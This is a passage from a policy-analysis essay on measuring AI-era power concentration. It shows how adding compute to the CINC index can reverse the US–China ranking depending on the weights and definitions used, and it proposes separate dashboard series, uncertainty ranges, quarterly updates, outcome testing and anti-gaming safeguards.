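*Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) compares its composite index with three benchmarks that were not inputs to it. The composite had a rank correlation of 0.70 with both the World Bank's logistics index and the Global Innovation Index. Its correlation with countries' ranks on a United Nations index of industrial competitiveness was −0.88, which also indicates agreement because the best country has the lowest rank number. However, the component meant to capture how well a country could keep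 its forces supplied was only weakly related to the logistics index. The composite therefore looked sound even though one of its components had not passed the most relevant check.

An index can also agree with other indices without measuring power, because rich, well-governed countries do well on most of them. Checking for agreement can still reveal a badly built index.

### Compute as a seventh component of CINC

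The simplest way to bring AI into an existing index is to add compute share to CINC as a seventh component with equal weight. Suppose the United States has a CINC score of 0.13 and China has 0.23. These are round assumptions, not version 7.0 scores, and they continue the direction of earlier changes. In 2007, the scores were 0.142 and 0.199. By location, the United States has 72 percent of AI compute and China about 10 percent. The new scores are:

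- United States: (6 × 0.13 + 0.72) / 7 = 0.214
- China: (6 × 0.23 + 0.10) / 7 = 0.211

Adding chips to the index turns China's lead of 77 percent into an American lead of just over 1 percent, even though nothing has changed in either country.

The reversal depends on the assumed CINC scores. With equal weights, the United States comes out ahead if its lead in compute share is more than six times China's lead in CINC, so an American lead of 62 percentage points in compute outweighs a Chinese lead of up to 0.103 in CINC. The assumed Chinese lead of 0.100 is just under that limit, while the 2007 lead of 0.057 is well below it. The Correlates of War Project includes CINC scores for 2022 in version 7.0, which would show whether China's lead that year was below the limit.

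The weight given to compute is just as important. If compute has weight w and the original CINC score has the rest, the United States leads when w is above 0.10 / 0.72, or 13.9 percent. Adding compute as a seventh equal component gives it a weight of 14.3 percent, which is just enough to put the United States ahead.

| Weight of compute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.130 | 0.230 |
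| 10% | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| 14.3% (one-seventh) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| 25% | 0.278 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 0.165 |

CINC has three dimensions (people, industry and arms), so an analyst who considers AI a fourth could reasonably give it 25 percent of the total weight. An analyst who considers compute just one more industrial input might give it 10 percent. Using the same data, the first would report a large American lead and the second a Chinese lead.

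Keeping the weight at one-seventh and changing the definition of compute share also changes the order:

| Measure of compute | US share | Chinese share | US score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | 10% | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Owner | 74% | 6% | 0.217 | 0.206 |
| Owner, with the highest smuggling estimate | 74% | 14% | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Number of chips, whatever their speed | 72% | 18% | 0.214 | 0.223 |

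The American ownership share counts only the five hyperscalers and xAI, so it is a minimum. The American share in the last row is an assumption. But it would have to exceed 78 percent to put the United States ahead, which would leave less than 4 percent of the world's chips for every other country.

A further row could count compute by user, but nobody has the national shares it would need. Starting from the shares by location, each percentage point of the world's compute that Chinese companies rent in American data centers would move from the American share to the Chinese one, narrowing the gap by two points. If they rented more than 1 percent of the world total there, China would be ahead again.

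A geometric version of the index, like Kadera and Sorokin's, would prevent a third country's purchases from changing the order of two others. With 7.2 times China's compute, the United States would lead if its geometric score on the original six components were at least 72 percent of China's. But the index would still need a weight for compute and a definition of it, and those choices caused the reversals above.

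Equal weights also don't give the components equal influence. Compute has one-seventh of the weight but accounts for 48 percent of the new American score and 7 percent of China's. The American figure is so high because the United States has a much larger share of compute than its average share of the other six resources. Adding any resource that one country dominates has this effect, so an index builder who knows which country dominates each resource can strongly influence which country ranks first by choosing what to include.

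The new index would also be ambiguous about concentration. The two countries' combined share rises from 36 to 43 percent, which suggests more concentration, but that share is now split almost evenly between them, which suggests less. Because the index only compares countries, neither figure would change if the American president gained personal control of every data center in the country.

### Kitchen's case for separate domains

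Kitchen would see a more basic problem with such a calculation than its sensitivity. The total has no unit and refers to no particular contest, so no fact could show that 15 percent is a better weight for compute than 13 percent. He therefore recommends dividing power into domains, by which he means the aspects of another state's behavior that a government wants to affect, such as its trade policy or its willingness to attack a neighbor.

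In each domain, Kitchen wants analysts to explain how a resource produces effects before they count it. They should also work out what counts as an advantage. Depending on the domain, what matters may be who ranks first, how large the gap is, or how far each actor is from the technological frontier. Only then can they decide whether to use totals, shares or amounts per person. He complains that analysts usually begin with whatever data are available.

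He accepts combining indicators when they measure similar things that can replace one another, which he thinks is most often true of economic, financial and technological resources, many of which have prices. He doubts that it is true even of armed forces, since land, naval, space and cyber forces do different jobs. By this standard, an analyst may add Nvidia's chips to Google's in H100-equivalents, with the usual reservations about chip ratings, but may not add chips to soldiers.

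Data on a domain can show where an actor has an advantage, but not what the actor could achieve with it. For that, Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games, in which people play the actors and respond to one another. Repeated rounds can show whose commitment lasts. A stronger side may win the first round and then lose interest, while a weaker side that cares more keeps returning to the issue. Simulations could also show how using an advantage weakens it. American financial sanctions have led other countries to call for alternative payment systems, and restrictions on chips and cloud access could similarly push China to replace American suppliers.

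The approach produces no clear answers, a drawback Kitchen partly acknowledges. A war game's result also depends on who takes part, so games in 2026 and 2028 could produce different results because the players were different. Simulation therefore works well for interpreting a trend in concentration but poorly for establishing that one exists.

Kitchen warns that raising a score can become the aim of policy. His warning covers dashboards as well as rankings, so replacing one score with eight charts doesn't remove the danger. He compares these measures to a fitness tracker, whose owner wants to be healthy but ends up pursuing a step count, and he doubts that disclaimers would prevent this.

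### What a single number is good for

A single number makes change easy to follow. Lowy Institute's *China* (2026) reports that China scored 73.6 points in the 2026 Asia Power Index, 0.1 less than the year before, and that the gap with the United States was the narrowest since the index began in 2018. The institute attributes the narrow gap to American missteps. These changes would be much harder to see in 131 separate indicators.

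But the overall score does not show why China held steady. Its diplomatic influence reached a record high, and the Lowy Institute judges that military modernization has given China an advantage in moving large forces rapidly around the Pacific. However, its economic ties with the rest of Asia weakened as its share of investment there fell. A government deciding how to respond would need to know which of these had changed, so it would need the components anyway.

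The second benefit is public attention. The proposal for the Power Disparity Index cites the Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education and helped to shift debates about development beyond economic growth. The new index is meant to do the same for debates about AI, which now center on what the technology can do and how many people use it.

An index can also help outsiders hold powerful actors to account. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, and developers have on average disclosed more since it appeared. Governments and customers were also asking for more information at the time, so the index may explain only part of the increase. American antitrust authorities use the HHI more formally, to judge whether a merger could give a company too much power over a market.

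The HHI example suggests that a single number should combine only quantities of the same kind. The HHI summarizes shares of one market, which all have the same unit, so Kitchen's objection to mixing soldiers with steel doesn't apply. It still supports comparison over time and gives the public a figure to ask about. A sensible compromise is therefore to publish one concentration figure for each resource and type of actor, without an overall score. Anyone who wants a total can choose their own weights but will need to justify them.

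### Separate series for states, companies and internal control

A workable dashboard would have three parts, since concentration can rise at one level while it falls at another.

| Actors compared | What to publish | How often | Outcomes to test against |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Compute by location and by owner's home country; worker-equivalents | Quarterly | Results of disputes over chips and cloud access |
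| Companies | Compute by owner and by user; worker-equivalents | Quarterly | Price rises, refusals of service, and whether customers could switch |
| People inside a government or company | People whose refusal could stop an action; share of tasks done without human approval; who can change a system's instructions | Yearly, and whenever the rules change | Whether officials obey courts, and whether anyone blocks an unlawful order |

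The first part needs both location and ownership because they expose a state's compute to different threats. Clancy and Naugle recount that on March 1, 2026, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another data center in Bahrain. The two Amazon sites were American-owned, but their location in the Gulf put them within range.

At first, most of the third part would be blank, because nobody publishes comparable figures on internal control. A dashboard can leave those cells empty so readers see what is missing, but a composite has to estimate the missing values or calculate the score without them. If an actor scores 0.8 and 0.7 on two components and the third is unknown, CINC's rule of averaging the remaining components gives 0.75, which looks like a complete score. If the missing component's true value were 0.1, the full average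 would be 0.53.

### Uncertainty and fixed comparison groups

Every figure and every change should come with its own range, because the two ranges can differ a great deal. Estimates of the effective number of AI users at the end of 2025 run from 12 to 31, largely because nobody knows how the compute outside five developers is divided. If this gap in the data affects every quarter's estimate in the same way, analysts may be fairly sure that concentration rose without knowing its level, but if the effect changes from quarter to quarter, even a large apparent rise could be an error.

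When the uncertainty comes from a choice of method, the publisher should show the result under each option. Moyer and colleagues did something similar when they forecast American and Chinese capabilities under 29 scenarios. For the seven-component index, an accurate headline would have been that the order of the two countries depends on the weight and on the definition of compute.

The list of actors should stay fixed for several years, because new entrants change the scores of everyone already on it. When the publisher updates the list, it should calculate one quarter's scores with both the old and new versions. Suppose the HHI of chip ownership is 0.125 with the old list. A new list that divides the "all others" category more finely and corrects several shares gives 0.115 for the same quarter and 0.120 for the next. A chart that switched lists between the two quarters would show concentration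 falling from 0.125 to 0.120, even though it rose by 4 percent when both quarters are measured with the new list.

### Updates that keep up with AI

The traditional indices come out far too slowly. Version 6.0 of the Correlates of War Project's data dates from 2021 and ends in 2016, according to Our World in Data. A later Our World in Data record shows that version 7.0 came out on February 25, 2026, and ends in 2022. In January 2026, the newest available scores were therefore for 2016.

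Such a delay matters little for population, which changes slowly, but compute that triples every year grows by about 32 percent in a quarter. If worker-equivalents really grow 76-fold a year, they roughly triple in a quarter, so even an annual figure would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

Quarterly figures would still miss sudden transfers, such as SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The publisher should report deals of that size when they happen and estimate their effect on the shares. It should also keep the old values when it revises the data, so that readers don't mistake a correction for a shift in power.

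The delay is also a problem for the seven-component index. An analyst who calculated it in late 2026 would have to combine 2022 figures for soldiers and steel with 2026 figures for chips. With separate series, each figure can keep its own date.

### Outcomes to test against

A dashboard's publisher should test whether it predicts the outcomes of conflicts. Disputes over chips, cloud access and AI rules are more frequent than wars, so they could provide evidence sooner. Before each dispute ends, the publisher could record the probability that the side with more compute will get what it wants, and later score the forecast by its squared error. If compute share predicted outcomes no better than GDP does, there would be little reason to treat it as a measure of power.

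The number of cases limits what such tests can show. With 400 recorded disputes, a measure that picked the winner 70 percent of the time would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, half that of a test on all the interstate wars since 1816. The record should also include any known demands that the weaker side accepted without a fight. Otherwise, it would have the same bias as the data on military disputes, which omit the cases where power worked best.

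Internal control is harder to test because coups and mass refusals are rare, and the dashboard is supposed to give warning before one happens. Auditors could extend the test of planted errors from single officials to whole agencies, using fake orders that plainly break the rules. If an agency has many people who could in theory refuse, but they approve every test order, its leaders face less of a check than its staffing records suggest.

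### Safeguards against gaming

Once a figure affects policy or reputation, the actors it covers will try to raise or lower it. A government that wants to look strong could buy chips and leave them idle, while a company that fears antitrust action would want its share to look smaller.

Splitting ownership on paper would be an easy way to lower measured concentration. If an owner with 25 percent of the world's compute moved half of it to an affiliate that it still controlled, the HHI for the distribution by owner would fall from 0.125 to 0.094. The effective number of owners would rise from 8.0 to 10.7, although the same people would control the same chips. The publisher should therefore count affiliates under common control as one actor and publish its reasons in doubtful cases. A company can also reduce its ownership share by renting chips instead of owning them, so the publisher should check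 the distribution by user when leasing rises.

Independent sources make false reports harder to sustain. A publisher can use electricity data to detect idle chips and sales records to find undeclared ones. To mislead the publisher, a company would have to make its chip count match both its power bills and its suppliers' accounts.

Auditors should choose sites and test orders at random and without notice. This conflicts somewhat with the openness a public measure needs so that outsiders can check how it works. The publisher can resolve most of the conflict by announcing the method and scoring rules in advance but keeping the chosen sites and orders secret until the audit is over.

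The publisher also needs to be independent of the actors it measures. The Power Disparity Index proposal suggests an established initiative such as Stanford's AI Index as a host, with contributors from academia, industry, government and civil society. Industry experts know things about data centers and AI systems that outsiders don't, so excluding them would make the figures worse. But they should not be able to veto an indicator, and no company or government being measured should provide so much of the funding that its withdrawal would end the project.
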